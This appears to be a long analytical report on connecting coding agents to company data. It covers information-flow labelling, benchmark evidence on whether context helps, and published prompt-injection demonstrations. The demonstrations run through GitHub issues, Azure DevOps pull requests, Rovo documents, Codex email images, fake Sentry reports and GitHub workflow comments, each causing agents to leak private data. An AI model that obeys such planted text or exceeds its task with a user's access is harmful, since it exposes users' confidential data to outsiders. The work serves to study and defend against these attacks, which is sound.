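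Labeling text by whether it can be trusted is harder than labeling it by who may read it. When a company's support software copies a customer's complaint into Jira, Jira may show the software as the author. A rule that treats everything written from an internal account as trusted would then include the customer's text. To avoid this, the connector would have to mark the copied text as coming from outside, and keep the mark when somebody pastes the text into another ticket.

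Broad labels are easier to assign but less accurate. Flowsh gives each web server one label, so a colleague's private code and a stranger's public issue have the same label if both come from GitHub. In the tests, Kim and colleagues also labelled package repositories as trusted, although anyone can publish on the large public ones. Items without a label can default to untrusted and readable only by the user. That's safe, but if a company labels little of its data, the agent will ask about nearly everything.

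Labels also don't help if a connector mishandles data internally. CaMeL and FIDES both assume that their tools work as intended. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) analysed 15,452 repositories of MCP servers and confirmed 118 unsafe paths in 87 of them, such as text from a request reaching a system command without proper checks. Those 87 are under 1% of the repositories, but the count includes only paths that the software flagged and the researchers then confirmed.

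### Labels that only grow stricter

Labels get stricter with each source and never relax by themselves, a problem known as label creep. Suppose 5% of a company's tickets, messages and documents contain text from outsiders. If an agent reads 20 items chosen at random, its context stays fully trusted only about 36% of the time. The real figure will vary by task because items on one subject tend to resemble each other. Still, a context layer that gathers more material will generally leave the agent less free to act on it.

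Much of this caution is unnecessary. In *Ghost in the Agent*, FIDES's tracking raised a false alarm in 94 of 140 cases where the sensitive data had no effect on the output, while the paper's own tracker did so in one. But when harmless sources covered the same topic, the paper's tracker raised a false alarm in all 14 cases, compared with nine for FIDES. This weakness matters for coding agents because an agent working on one bug reads many sources about the same topic.

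Dividing the work between several agents can slow label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks without a language model and measured the share of tool calls that involved a sensitive label. That share fell when agents could pass data directly to whoever needed it, instead of through a coordinator that picked up every label. It also fell when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. Adding agents helped too, but the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement prevented label creep entirely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need ways to declassify data.

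Software could instead estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the other labels. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels on an agent using the small model Qwen3-8B, but missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. Removing labels this way makes flow control more convenient but gives up the guarantee that was the main argument for it, and by Willison's standard, an attacker would look for the flows it misses.

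### When the next step depends on untrusted text

Plan-first designs suit a request such as sending Bob a reminder, where the steps are clear in advance. CaMeL's plan can contain branches, but the planning model has to write them before it sees any results. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) points out that coding agents have to inspect files, run commands and revise their ideas when the commands fail. In the refund case, nobody could have planned to look for a frozen refund service before finding the disabled check.

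Hu and colleagues divide the work between an agent that reads the untrusted bug report but can't change anything, and another that changes the code but never sees the report. The first agent sends the second short hints about the next step. Hu and colleagues report that this kept task completion high and prevented attacks in tests on a modified version of SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bugs from GitHub. The design assumes that current models are hard to hijack with a short message. That may be true of strange commands, but "switch the duplicate check back on" is short, sounds like ordinary advice and would freeze the refund service again.

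*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) takes a less restrictive approach. It lets an agent keep using tools after reading untrusted text, but flow rules limit what the agent can do with them. The agent could then investigate freely, and the rules would restrict it only when it tried to change something important or send data out. Flowsh works in much the same way, and its results show where difficulties remain. The figures below show completed runs on the office and engineering tasks.

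| Data the task needs | Nobody to approve | Ideal reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted data only | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Untrusted but no confidential data | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and confidential data | 6 of 27 | 21 of 27 |

The refund bug belongs in the bottom row, as does much of the work a team would buy a context layer for. With a reviewer, tasks in that row needed about 2.5 approvals each. That's tolerable if the requests make clear what data would go where, but an agent can't do this work overnight with nobody available to approve it.

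A team can move some tasks out of the bottom row. An isolated model could reduce the complaint to a form with fixed choices, such as the service affected and the type of fault, so the agent never reads the customer's words. This would probably be enough for the refund bug, but not for a fault that only a customer's long error report explains. Narrow tokens also help, because an agent that can't open a restricted page doesn't pick up its label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends using flow control alongside least privilege, not in place of it.

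## Does organisational data make coding agents work better?

Flow rules restrict how an agent can act on private data, and the other safeguards have drawbacks too. A team can avoid these drawbacks by never connecting Slack or Confluence, so it needs to know how much that data would help its coding agents.

Sellers such as Unblocked (*Your agents know the code. Give them the rest of the context*) say that missing context is the main cause of poor agent work. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), which describes a system already in use, argues that "access is not knowledge", because an agent that can open every file may still not know about recent fixes or unwritten procedures. Sceptics reply that a well-kept repository with a short instruction file is enough, and that more material distracts the model.

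Both sides accept that irrelevant text makes coding agents perform worse. Unblocked concludes that companies should pay for better selection of what agents see, while a sceptic would conclude that they should connect less data.

### Unblocked's tests

Unblocked's largest published test compares Claude Code using separate MCP connectors with Claude Code using Unblocked on 107 coding tasks. According to *A Pile of MCP Connectors Is Not a Context Engine*, from July 2026, the agent passed 80.4% of the tasks with Unblocked and 69.8% with the connectors. With Unblocked, it also cost 62% less and used 76% fewer tokens. A language model scored the work without being told which setup had produced it.

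Unblocked adapted the tasks from EnterpriseRAG-Bench, a set of questions about computer-generated company documents that include misfiled pages and contradictions. The benchmark tests document search, which is what Unblocked sells. The post gives no example of a question turned into a coding task.

More importantly, both setups had access to the company's data, so the test can't show whether an agent needs that data at all. It's evidence for delivering the data through a shared index rather than live connectors, but it's little help to a team deciding whether to connect Slack.

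The cost difference is probably too large to be due to chance. But Unblocked does much of the searching and reconciling on its own servers, and it doesn't say whether it counted that work or the subscription when calculating the 62%.

The figures of 48% fewer tokens and 83% faster come from a different test, in which Unblocked ran one task twice, once with its product and once without. The agent had to add a new mode for some Claude models without breaking older code. Unblocked's *Cut token costs by half* reports that the run without Unblocked used 20.9 million tokens, cost $20.30 and took 2 hours 33 minutes, while the run with it used 10.8 million tokens, cost $8.09 and took 25 minutes. The run without Unblocked went wrong early, with 12 compilation failures, and a second attempt might have gone better or worse.

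In another single-task test, from April 2026, the agent had to add a settings switch to a code-review product. It used 42% fewer tokens and finished 27% sooner with Unblocked, but the run without Unblocked ended without a working change, so the time saving is measured against an unfinished job. The agent without Unblocked had no connectors, so this test, unlike the 107-task one, compares having the data with not having it. However, it did so only once, and Unblocked's *Same Prompt, Same Model, Different Context* acknowledges that "one run is not a population".

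### What 107 tasks can resolve

Suppose two separate groups of n tasks have pass rates p₁ and p₂. The 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

With 107 tasks in each group and pass rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 13 percentage points. At Unblocked's pass rates it's about 11.5, so the measured gain of 10.6 points would be compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about 22.

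Running the same tasks in both setups can narrow this, because tasks that pass or fail both times no longer add noise. If b tasks pass only with Unblocked and c pass only with the connectors, the margin becomes

1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

Whether the gain of 11 tasks is distinguishable from zero depends on how many tasks passed only with Unblocked and how many passed only with the connectors, and Unblocked hasn't published these counts. If they were 15 and four, the margin of error would be about 8 points and the gain would be distinguishable from zero. If they were 25 and 14, the margin would be about 11 points and the result would be uncertain.

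It also hasn't stated how often it ran each task. A single run of all 107 tasks can't give 69.8%, since 74 passes would be 69.2% and 75 would be 70.1%. Three runs of each task would fit both published percentages (224 and 258 passes out of 321), and so would a single run with one task missing from the connector results. Repeated runs reduce the noise from an agent's inconsistency, but they don't make the 107 tasks more representative of a company's work.

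### LinkedIn's in-house system

LinkedIn built its own context layer, Contextual Agent Playbooks and Tools (CAPT), on MCP. *Context Engineering at LinkedIn* (Prakash, 2026) describes a system that gives coding agents code search, runbooks (instructions for operating a service) and written procedures for common jobs. LinkedIn's agents also use pull request history, according to InfoQ. ZenML's *Contextual Agent Playbooks and Tools* (2026) reports that over 1,000 engineers use CAPT for tasks including debugging incidents, analysing data and removing finished experiments.

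Prakash credits the system with automating more than 600 workflows and raising productivity by 20%, with no loss of reliability. The 20% isn't necessarily an average over the 600 workflows. The published summary of the talk doesn't define productivity or identify a comparison group. If LinkedIn compared engineers who used CAPT with those who didn't, the users may already have been more productive. If it compared the same engineers before and after, better models could explain part of the gain. The same uncertainties apply to ZenML's figure of 70% less time spent triaging issues.

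Even if the 20% figure is accurate, it doesn't show how much private data helps, because CAPT supplies tools and procedures together with organisational knowledge. A good procedure for removing old experiments, for example, saves time without access to anyone's Slack messages. LinkedIn also has thousands of microservices and many internal frameworks that no public model was trained on, so a small company with ordinary tools should expect a smaller gain.

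### Trials of instruction files

The sceptics prefer a file such as AGENTS.md, which is kept in the repository and contains instructions for agents on how to build, test and change the code. Researchers have tested these files more carefully than any commercial context layer, and the results offer little support for writing long ones.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four coding agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar Python projects. Context files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the SWE-bench Lite tasks and 2 points on the new tasks, and raised costs by 20% and 23% respectively. On the new tasks, context files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21), and raised costs by up to 19%.

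The agents did read the files and follow them. They used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the codebase didn't help them find the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to instructions that an agent can't find elsewhere in the repository.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three Python projects, three times in each setup, for a total of 288 scored runs.

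| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No context file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The full file in every prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Files to consult when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The trial is too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri estimates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. The analysis of near misses is more informative. Agents that almost solved a task had usually made a programming mistake, such as connecting a check incorrectly, that no fact in the context file would have prevented.

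One fact in a project's file did help. The file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per run with the warning, compared with 3.7 times without it. Its average time fell by about 23%, although this is based on five tasks. A short note about something unexpectedly slow may help more than pages of description.

Findings conflict on whether AGENTS.md files make coding agents more efficient. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) found that the files cut average completion time and output tokens by about 20% each, while Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. The studies used different agents and tasks, and nobody has reconciled their results.

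### Why these trials may miss the benefit

Sellers can fairly object that such trials leave little for organisational data to add. Gloaguen and colleagues found many of the original task descriptions too vague to test, so they had a model rewrite them using the pull request, any linked issue and the eventual fix. The new descriptions were checked to make sure they didn't give away the solution, but they did include precise specifications. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a benchmark of longer tasks, also adds details from issue discussions, commit messages and pull requests to its task descriptions.

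This makes the tests fair to agents, but it also gives them much of the information a context layer would otherwise have to find. In the refund case, the equivalent would be rewriting the ticket to specify that every refund needs a unique key and that the old check should stay off, so the agent would not need the Slack thread.

The scoring also misses some of the harm. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, notes that past pull requests contain design constraints that pass rates don't capture. An agent that switched the refund check back on might pass every test, because the outage happened under weekend traffic that no test reproduces.

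The trials give good reason to doubt that long instruction files help coding agents, but weaker reason to doubt that tickets and chat do. Khatri used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have overtaken. As agents make fewer programming mistakes, missing facts may account for a larger share of their remaining failures.

### Agents given project history

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing organisational data. In this study, Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through a project's earlier tasks in order. Memory products stored lessons from those attempts, and the agent then tried a later task with the lessons available. Four of the twelve authors work at the company MemoraX AI.

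On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, it succeeded 35.3% of the time without memory and up to 42.6% with it, depending on the product and the history. The lessons mostly helped the agent make better edits within a file rather than find the right file.

Memory also made the agent fail some tasks it could otherwise do. On 50 tasks the agent usually solved, its success rate was 94.0% without memory. With memory, the average across five products was 94.9% when the history contained only related work and 93.5% when it also contained unrelated work, as a real company's history does. Weighting the results by the study's 133 hard and 211 easy tasks gives an overall gain of about two percentage points with only related history and one point with mixed history.

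Chen and colleagues traced 115 failures to the agent's use of memory. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage, sometimes after it had found the correct file. Sceptics worry about this kind of distraction, and it happened with related history too. Giving the agent complete records of its earlier attempts, instead of summaries, cut its steps by about 34% but gave it two to seven times as much text to read.

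These histories came from an agent's own attempts at public tasks and contained no arguments between colleagues or reasons that existed only in chat, so the gain of one or two points may understate what a company's records could add. *SWE-Exp* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported a 73.0% success rate for an agent that reused past experience, but compared it mainly with other agent systems, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the experience.

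Code from other repositories is another kind of organisational data, and is usually less sensitive than chat. *CodeScaleBench* (Jarmak, 2026) tested Sourcegraph's code search on 370 tasks. One agent had all the code on its own machine, and the other could reach it only through Sourcegraph's tools. Sourcegraph, which sells the tools, reports that the average score was only 0.035 higher with them, where 1 is complete success. The gains were mainly in large codebases and in tasks that spanned several repositories, such as tracing a fault between services. Many other kinds of task showed no clear change. The average cost per task was $0.51 with the tools, compared with $0.73 without them.

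### Can agents find the answer in Slack?

Chat can help an agent only if the agent finds the right message and understands it. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with 140 questions about research projects recorded in 15 Slack channels, 14 GitHub repositories and nine Google Docs. People and agents carried out the projects for the benchmark, so the chat is realistic but does not come from a company. The benchmark measures how well agents answer questions, not how well they write code.

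The best agent, using Gemini 4 Argon, scored 80%, and most of the 33 combinations of model and agent software scored below 66%. Three researchers, who could use AI tools, averaged 84.5%. An agent that looks up why a check was disabled may therefore return a wrong reason fairly often, with a link to a real message that makes it look convincing.

Some of the mistakes support Unblocked's argument about searches that stop too early. When asked for the last meeting between two people, an agent might find one in a channel, check the messages around it and miss a later meeting in another channel. Other mistakes are a problem for any team that gives agents access to chat, which contains more abandoned plans than a repository does. Agents treated plans as finished work, and one invented the contents of a section that a team had only talked about writing.

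Li and colleagues also compared live Slack tools with a plain export of the messages, which the agent could search with ordinary commands.

| Model | Live tools over MCP | Exported files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.9% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 27.0% | 43.1% |

The export raised scores by about eight points on average across seven models, but by only one point for the strongest model. It also cut that model's costs by 54%, which independently supports the sellers' claim that separate connectors waste tokens. But the test used a folder of files and a search command, which costs far less than a commercial index. This is also the least safe arrangement, because the exported messages have no access-control lists and Slack keeps no record of who read them.

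### The case for connecting less

The independent results support starting small, with a short file in the repository that lists warnings and unusual rules. Such a file takes little effort, and colleagues can review every line of it. Searching more of the company's code seems worthwhile when the work crosses repositories. No independent trial has yet properly tested whether access to tickets and chat improves an agent's code.

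A person can also supply the missing context. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025), about agents that make changes across many of its codebases, treats choosing the instructions and tools for each job as a skill. A developer who remembers the refund outage could paste two sentences about it into the request, so the agent wouldn't need access to the private channel. This fails when the developer doesn't know about the outage, which is when a context layer would be most useful. Adding context by hand also takes time that sellers of context layers promise to save.

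A team could therefore connect the least risky sources first, starting with tickets and past pull requests, and add private chat only if agents keep making mistakes that chat would have prevented. Reviewers could record each change that went wrong because the agent lacked a fact, and where that fact was. After a few months, the team would have a rough count of these mistakes for each source.

### A trial that would settle the question

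A better trial would use a company's own past tickets in their original wording. For each ticket, it would restore the code and all connected data to their state just before work began, then run the same agent in five setups.

| Setup | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| A | The repository and a short instruction file |
| B | A, plus tickets and past pull requests |
| C | B, plus chat and documents through live connectors |
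| D | The same sources as C through a shared index |
| E | A, plus relevant passages that an engineer has picked by hand |

Comparing E with A would show roughly how much perfect retrieval could help. If E did no better than A, there would be little reason to buy any context layer. The difference between C and B would show the value of chat and documents, which carry much of the privacy risk. Unblocked's 107-task test resembles only the comparison between D and C.

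Hiding the answers from agents would be hard. When Chen and colleagues let their agent use the web freely, it often found the published fixes and solved 93% of tasks, compared with 73% when they blocked this. Li and colleagues found agents reading the answer key through an access token that the researchers had given them. A context layer makes the problem worse because its index may contain past discussion of the fix the agent is supposed to work out.

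Tests should provide only part of the score. Engineers who know the system should review each change without knowing which setup produced it, and decide whether they would merge it and whether it repeats a known mistake. The company should also record the engineers' review time and the full cost, including subscriptions.

The number of tasks a company needs for a test depends on how many change outcome between setups. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain with one run per setup, it would need about 155 tasks if 20% of them changed outcome, and about 235 if 30% did. Khatri's simulations give a similar range of 120 to 200. Detecting a 5-point gain would take more than 600 tasks.

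Many companies have enough history for the smaller version. *Skill Issue* (2026), which turned merged pull requests from open-source projects into graded tasks, got 119 usable tasks from 660 pull requests in one project and 131 from 452 in another. At the lower rate, 200 tasks would require about 1,100 merged pull requests. Unblocked's free comparison tool already runs a task with and without its product and records tokens, time and a model's score, so most of the remaining work would be for engineers to restore old data and judge the results.

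## Can text planted in tickets and pull requests make agents leak data?

Planted text can make agents leak private data even when permission systems work as designed. Since 2025, security researchers have repeatedly put text where an outsider could write it and let an agent with someone else's access read it, and private data reached people who had no right to it. The researchers were testing the claim that permission mirroring gives nobody new access, which is how sellers of context layers usually answer worries about private channels and restricted pages.

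Most of these researchers work for firms that sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit from alarming results. But Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub have each accepted at least one of the findings, which makes the research hard to dismiss as marketing.

### GitHub's MCP server in 2025

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) was an early demonstration that text planted in an issue can make an agent leak private data. A user with one public repository and several private ones asked an agent, Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, to look through the open issues in the public one. Invariant had planted text in one of those issues, which anyone with a GitHub account could have done. The agent then read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request on the public one, including the names of private projects, the user's salary and the user's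 plans to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose to allow them all. It argues that GitHub couldn't have fixed the problem by patching its server, since every tool worked as intended.

GitHub has reduced the exposure since then. Its lockdown mode would have hidden the stranger's issue from the agent, but users who want help with strangers' bug reports can't use it for that. Its scanner for passwords and other secrets would probably have missed the salary, and GitHub acknowledges that scanning doesn't stop leaks of non-secret data. Soon after Invariant's report, Maple wrote in *The Dark Side of "Just Hooking Up" AI Agents to GitHub* that there was no known active attack of this kind and no easy and complete fix.

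Invariant sells a tool that can limit an agent to one repository per session. That rule would have blocked this leak, but it doesn't cover tickets or chat. It would also stop an agent from tracing a fault between services, one of the jobs where searching several repositories seems most useful.

In June 2025, the security firm Cato Networks demonstrated an attack much closer to the refund case. An outsider submitted a support ticket containing planted text, and an employee handled it with an AI tool connected to Atlassian's MCP server. According to Willison (2025), the agent followed the planted text using the employee's access and could put internal data into the outsider's ticket. The outsider didn't need an employee's account or a website for collecting the data.

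### Azure DevOps: a leak within one company

Microsoft's Azure DevOps holds code, work items, wikis and the pipelines that build and release software. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in the official Azure DevOps MCP server. Anyone with access to a single project could plant text in a pull request's description. The web page didn't display that text to human reviewers, but the server passed it to their agents.

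When a colleague asked an agent to review the pull request, the agent used the colleague's access to open a pipeline in a different project. It also read confidential wiki pages there and posted their contents as a reply on the attacker's pull request. Underhill points out that some teams start such reviews automatically, so nobody has to ask for one.

The attacker in this case has an account, and could be a contractor, an employee on another team or an intruder with one stolen login. The data never leaves Azure DevOps, so a company that filters its outgoing web traffic would see nothing unusual. Removing the agent's permission to post would close this route. The reviewer could still read the agent's comments on screen and copy over the useful ones, which would be slower but seems reasonable for projects that mix contractors and confidential work.

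Microsoft acknowledged the report, assessed the problem and put it in its queue. Underhill's article, from 22 July 2026, mentions no completed fix and no attack by anyone other than the researchers.

### Spotlighting and its limits

Microsoft already had a partial defence called spotlighting. A model otherwise receives the user's request and a stranger's pull request as one stream of text, so spotlighting marks the untrusted text to distinguish it from the user's instructions. The software might put markers before and after the text, or insert a special character between the words, and tell the model to treat anything marked as information only.

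The Azure DevOps server spotlighted pipeline and wiki content but not pull request descriptions. In Manifold's demonstration, it would therefore have marked the confidential wiki page as untrusted but not the attacker's text. Microsoft can fix this by marking descriptions too. But text written by other people needs to be marked in every tool that returns it, and a server may have dozens of tools.

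Even with complete coverage, spotlighting only makes attacks harder, as the researchers told Underhill's readers. The model still reads the marked text and decides what to do, and no software outside the model enforces the distinction between data and instructions, as flow rules would. That distinction is also blurry in engineering work, because tickets and review comments are requests for changes. An agent that refused every request in marked text couldn't work on tickets at all. An agent therefore has to judge which requests fit the job, and an attacker will write text that seems to fit.

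Attackers can also plant instructions in a tool's description, which explains to the model what the tool is for, rather than in the content the tool returns. Microsoft (2025) warns of this attack, known as "tool poisoning". The operator of a hosted MCP server can change a tool's description after a company has approved the server. Marks on tickets and pull requests wouldn't prevent this attack, because the model normally relies on tool descriptions to decide how to work.

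### Rovo and the web address that carried tickets

Atlassian's Rovo assistant answers questions using data from Jira, Confluence and connected systems. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a document found online and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Text hidden in the document gets Rovo to add the contents of tickets and Confluence pages to a web address and open it. The website's owner can then read the data in the site's visitor logs. A user who returns to the chat later sees sensible suggestions for the tickets and no sign of the leak.

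PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, demonstrated the attack only with an uploaded file. It says the text could also be in support tickets, web pages or connected apps, which is plausible because Rovo reads them all. It also calls the attack "zero-click". The Hacker News (2026) is rightly more cautious, since the user has to give Rovo the document and make a request, although no one has to approve the step that sends the data out.

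The attack also worked after an administrator had turned off web search. According to PromptArmor, that setting stops Rovo from searching the web but still lets it open pages. An administrator could easily believe that turning off search had prevented this kind of leak. The underlying fault is that Rovo would open an address it had composed itself. Anthropic's limit on which addresses Claude's web tool may open would have stopped this version of the attack.

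PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May 2026 and received a case number. It followed up in June and July, heard nothing more and published its report on 5 August. The Hacker News could not confirm a fix as of 8 August, and found no evidence in the report of an attack on a real organisation.

Varonis, another security firm, found a different way into the same assistant, and Atlassian fixed that one. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a link that opened Rovo with the attacker's request already entered. If a signed-in employee clicked it once, Rovo could find internal data and send it to an outside site. The tester obtained a private API key from Confluence this way, and also tried the technique on data from SharePoint and Outlook. The Hacker News reports that Atlassian made the fix on 8 July and paid a $6,000 reward, but neither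 firm's disclosure establishes whether the fix affected PromptArmor's attack. Varonis reported no real attacks either.

Companies that want to limit the exposure have to check their settings, because Rovo is on by default on the Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans. Mascellino reports that customers can't remove it completely, though administrators can block its features in individual apps. On a site with several apps from the Jira family, Rovo's search and chat remain available until an administrator has blocked Rovo in every one of those apps.

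Both findings concern Atlassian's own assistant. A coding agent that reads Jira through the Rovo MCP Server uses its own tools to open web pages, so its exposure depends on how the agent's maker has restricted those tools.

### Codex and the image that sent email

Chat applications often display images in a model's answers. If an answer includes an image's web address, the application requests the image from that address, and any data written into the address reaches whoever runs the server. The agent doesn't need a web tool for this, because the application makes the request.

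PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* demonstrates this route against an update that extended OpenAI's Codex from coding to everyday office work. A user asked Codex to sort through their email, and one message, which anyone could have sent, contained planted text. Codex then produced an image address that submitted the contents of other emails, including legal correspondence and financial plans, to an online form. The user did nothing after the first request, and Codex didn't display the emails as it reviewed them.

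The form was on Google's service, which many companies allow through their network filters. A list of approved websites gives little protection if an attacker can open a free account on one of them.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 21 April 2026 and published its findings a month later, and OpenAI has fixed it. A public vulnerability record, CVE-2026-14898, describes the same mechanism in the Codex desktop application for macOS. It probably concerns the same flaw, though it doesn't name PromptArmor. Rapid7's copy of the record lists source code, API keys and data from connected tools among what an attacker could have obtained, so the risk to an engineering team went well beyond email. It also reports no known exploitation "in the wild".

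Rovo also displays images in its answers. PromptArmor identifies this as a second way data could leak but hasn't demonstrated a complete attack that uses it. If Atlassian restricts the tool that opens web pages, it will need to check the images too.

### Error reports and automated reviewers

Sentry collects errors from running applications. Websites that use it publish a key that lets visitors' browsers submit error reports, so almost anyone can submit one. *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how Tenet Security submitted false reports that looked like Sentry's own repair advice. When developers asked their agents to fix open errors, the agents ran commands from the reports with the developers' full permissions. Those commands could read private code and cloud credentials and send them anywhere the developer's machine could reach.

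Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) calls this controlled testing but also reports that agents acted on the planted text at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. So some of the targets were real, though the attackers were researchers. Muncaster reports no response from Sentry and no case of criminals using the method.

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University published "Comment and Control", an attack on agents that run automatically on GitHub. Outsiders could write the titles and comments that the agents read, and the agents could access the API keys and tokens of the workflows they ran in. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how credentials leaked through GitHub itself, for instance in a published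 security finding or a log. Two of the three agents started without any action by the target company, but a person had to give Copilot the issue.

The vendors confirmed the findings and paid the researchers between $100 and $1,337. Anthropic rated its case critical and removed one of the agent's tools. Google added warnings to the model's standing instructions, and GitHub classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. According to Guan, the agents from Anthropic and Google still had more tools than they needed, so new planted text might work where the old text failed. Guan didn't test this fully for Anthropic's agent.

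The Register reported that none of the three vendors had issued a public advisory or a CVE number, and Guan knew of users still on a vulnerable version. SecurityWeek reports no real attacks. Microsoft separately found that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action could expose workflow secrets in a similar way, which suggests that finding this kind of flaw didn't depend on one team's unusual skill.

### Why the permission checks passed

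A permission check covers the user the agent works for, but not whoever later receives the data. In the Azure DevOps case, the reviewer had permission to read the other project's wiki, so the check correctly passed. The attacker didn't have that permission, but no part of the system checked for it.

*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) gives an example from supercomputers at research institutions. A scientist who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to find out why a job failed in project A. If planted text in a log leads the agent to read project B's data, it becomes what Li calls a "hijacked authorized agent". The computer records permitted activity by a legitimate user. The agent has gone beyond its task, but the computer has no record of the task to check against.

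More accurate mirroring wouldn't have changed the outcome in these cases, but other limits would have, as the comparison below shows for the routes the researchers demonstrated.

| Case | Who was entitled to the data | Who received it | A limit that would have blocked this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server | Owner of the private repositories | Anyone on the internet | A token for the public repository only |
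| Azure DevOps | The reviewer | A person with access to one project | A token for the project under review |
| Rovo, uploaded file | The user | Owner of an outside website | No opening of addresses the agent composed |
| Codex | The user | Owner of an online form | No automatic loading of outside images |
| Sentry | The developer | Whoever the planted commands contacted | A sandbox without credentials or open internet access |
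| Automated agents on GitHub | The workflow | People who could read the comment or log | No secrets where the agent reads outsiders' text |

Unlike in the other cases, the agent in the last case used a workflow's credentials instead of a person's, so there was no user whose permissions it could mirror.

Permission mirroring still limits the damage. The Hacker News notes that the Rovo findings involved data that one signed-in user could access, not everything the company had stored. An agent that used an administrator's key for everybody would have exposed far more. A company can also reduce what each user can access, and Varonis recommends keeping legal, personnel, finance and incident-response material out of the assistant's reach. Excluding incident records is awkward for an engineering team, because they describe weaknesses an attacker could use, but an agent would also learn from them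 why somebody disabled the refund check.

Li proposes that the software record what each task needs and label every piece of text with its source, but acknowledges that people often can't define the scope of exploratory work in advance. It is hard to set the scope of a narrow token for the refund bug for the same reason.

### How often planted text succeeds

Muncaster writes that Tenet reported an 85% success rate for the attack across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the planted commands even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. This result is more useful to a buyer than a score for a model alone because it covers complete products with their usual safeguards.

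It isn't a general rate for coding agents. Tenet sells security for AI agents and chose the targets and the disguise, and agents probably follow text that imitates a trusted tool's advice more often than a strange request in a customer's complaint. The tests date from June 2026 or earlier, and newer models may do better. If Tenet made about 100 independent attempts, the margin of sampling error would be roughly seven points either way, but the choice of targets matters much more.

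AI companies publish their own attack success rates in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. These rates are comparable only if the tests were similar. A model may resist a fixed collection of planted texts and still fail when an attacker rewrites the text after each refusal. A success rate per attempt will also look lower than the share of tasks in which at least one of several attempts succeeds. A test of the model alone leaves out the application around it, which was at fault when Codex loaded an outside image.

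A low attack success rate protects a single organisation better than it protects organisations as a group. Tenet counted 2,388 organisations with Sentry keys that an attacker could use, but not how many of them let agents read the errors. Suppose a tenth do, or about 239, and an attacker sends the same false report to all of them. At an 85% success rate, about 203 agents would follow it. At 1%, the attacker would expect two or three successes and, if the attempts were independent, would have about a 91% chance of at least one. Each organisation's risk would be 85 times lower, but the attack might still be worthwhile because sending the extra reports takes almost no effort.

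Better models therefore help, but a team shouldn't treat a low score as permission to give an agent every credential a developer has.

### What demonstrations can't show about frequency

Vendors can fairly reply that researchers staged all of these attacks. The Codex record reports no known exploitation, and neither of the Rovo disclosures describes a real victim. Recorded incidents of prompt injection in general are also relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, still put prompt injection first among the risks of language models in August 2026, for the third year in a row. That ranking reflects what practitioners worry about, so it can't be used as a count of attacks.

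A demonstration shows that an attack can work in a particular setup, but not how many attackers have tried it, how many companies use that setup, or whether criminals have easier ways to get the same data. An attacker with stolen passwords, for example, doesn't have to guess which agent will read a ticket.

The lack of known victims is less reassuring because victims can't be expected to notice these attacks. In PromptArmor's attack on Rovo, the chat looked normal afterwards. Varonis found that its own attack left a record resembling ordinary research, and the reads in Azure DevOps appeared under the name of a reviewer who had permission to make them. Li argues that investigators can't work out afterwards what a task was meant to involve unless the agent's software recorded it at the time. Customers also have no reason to look for signs of an attack when the vendor publishes no advisory.

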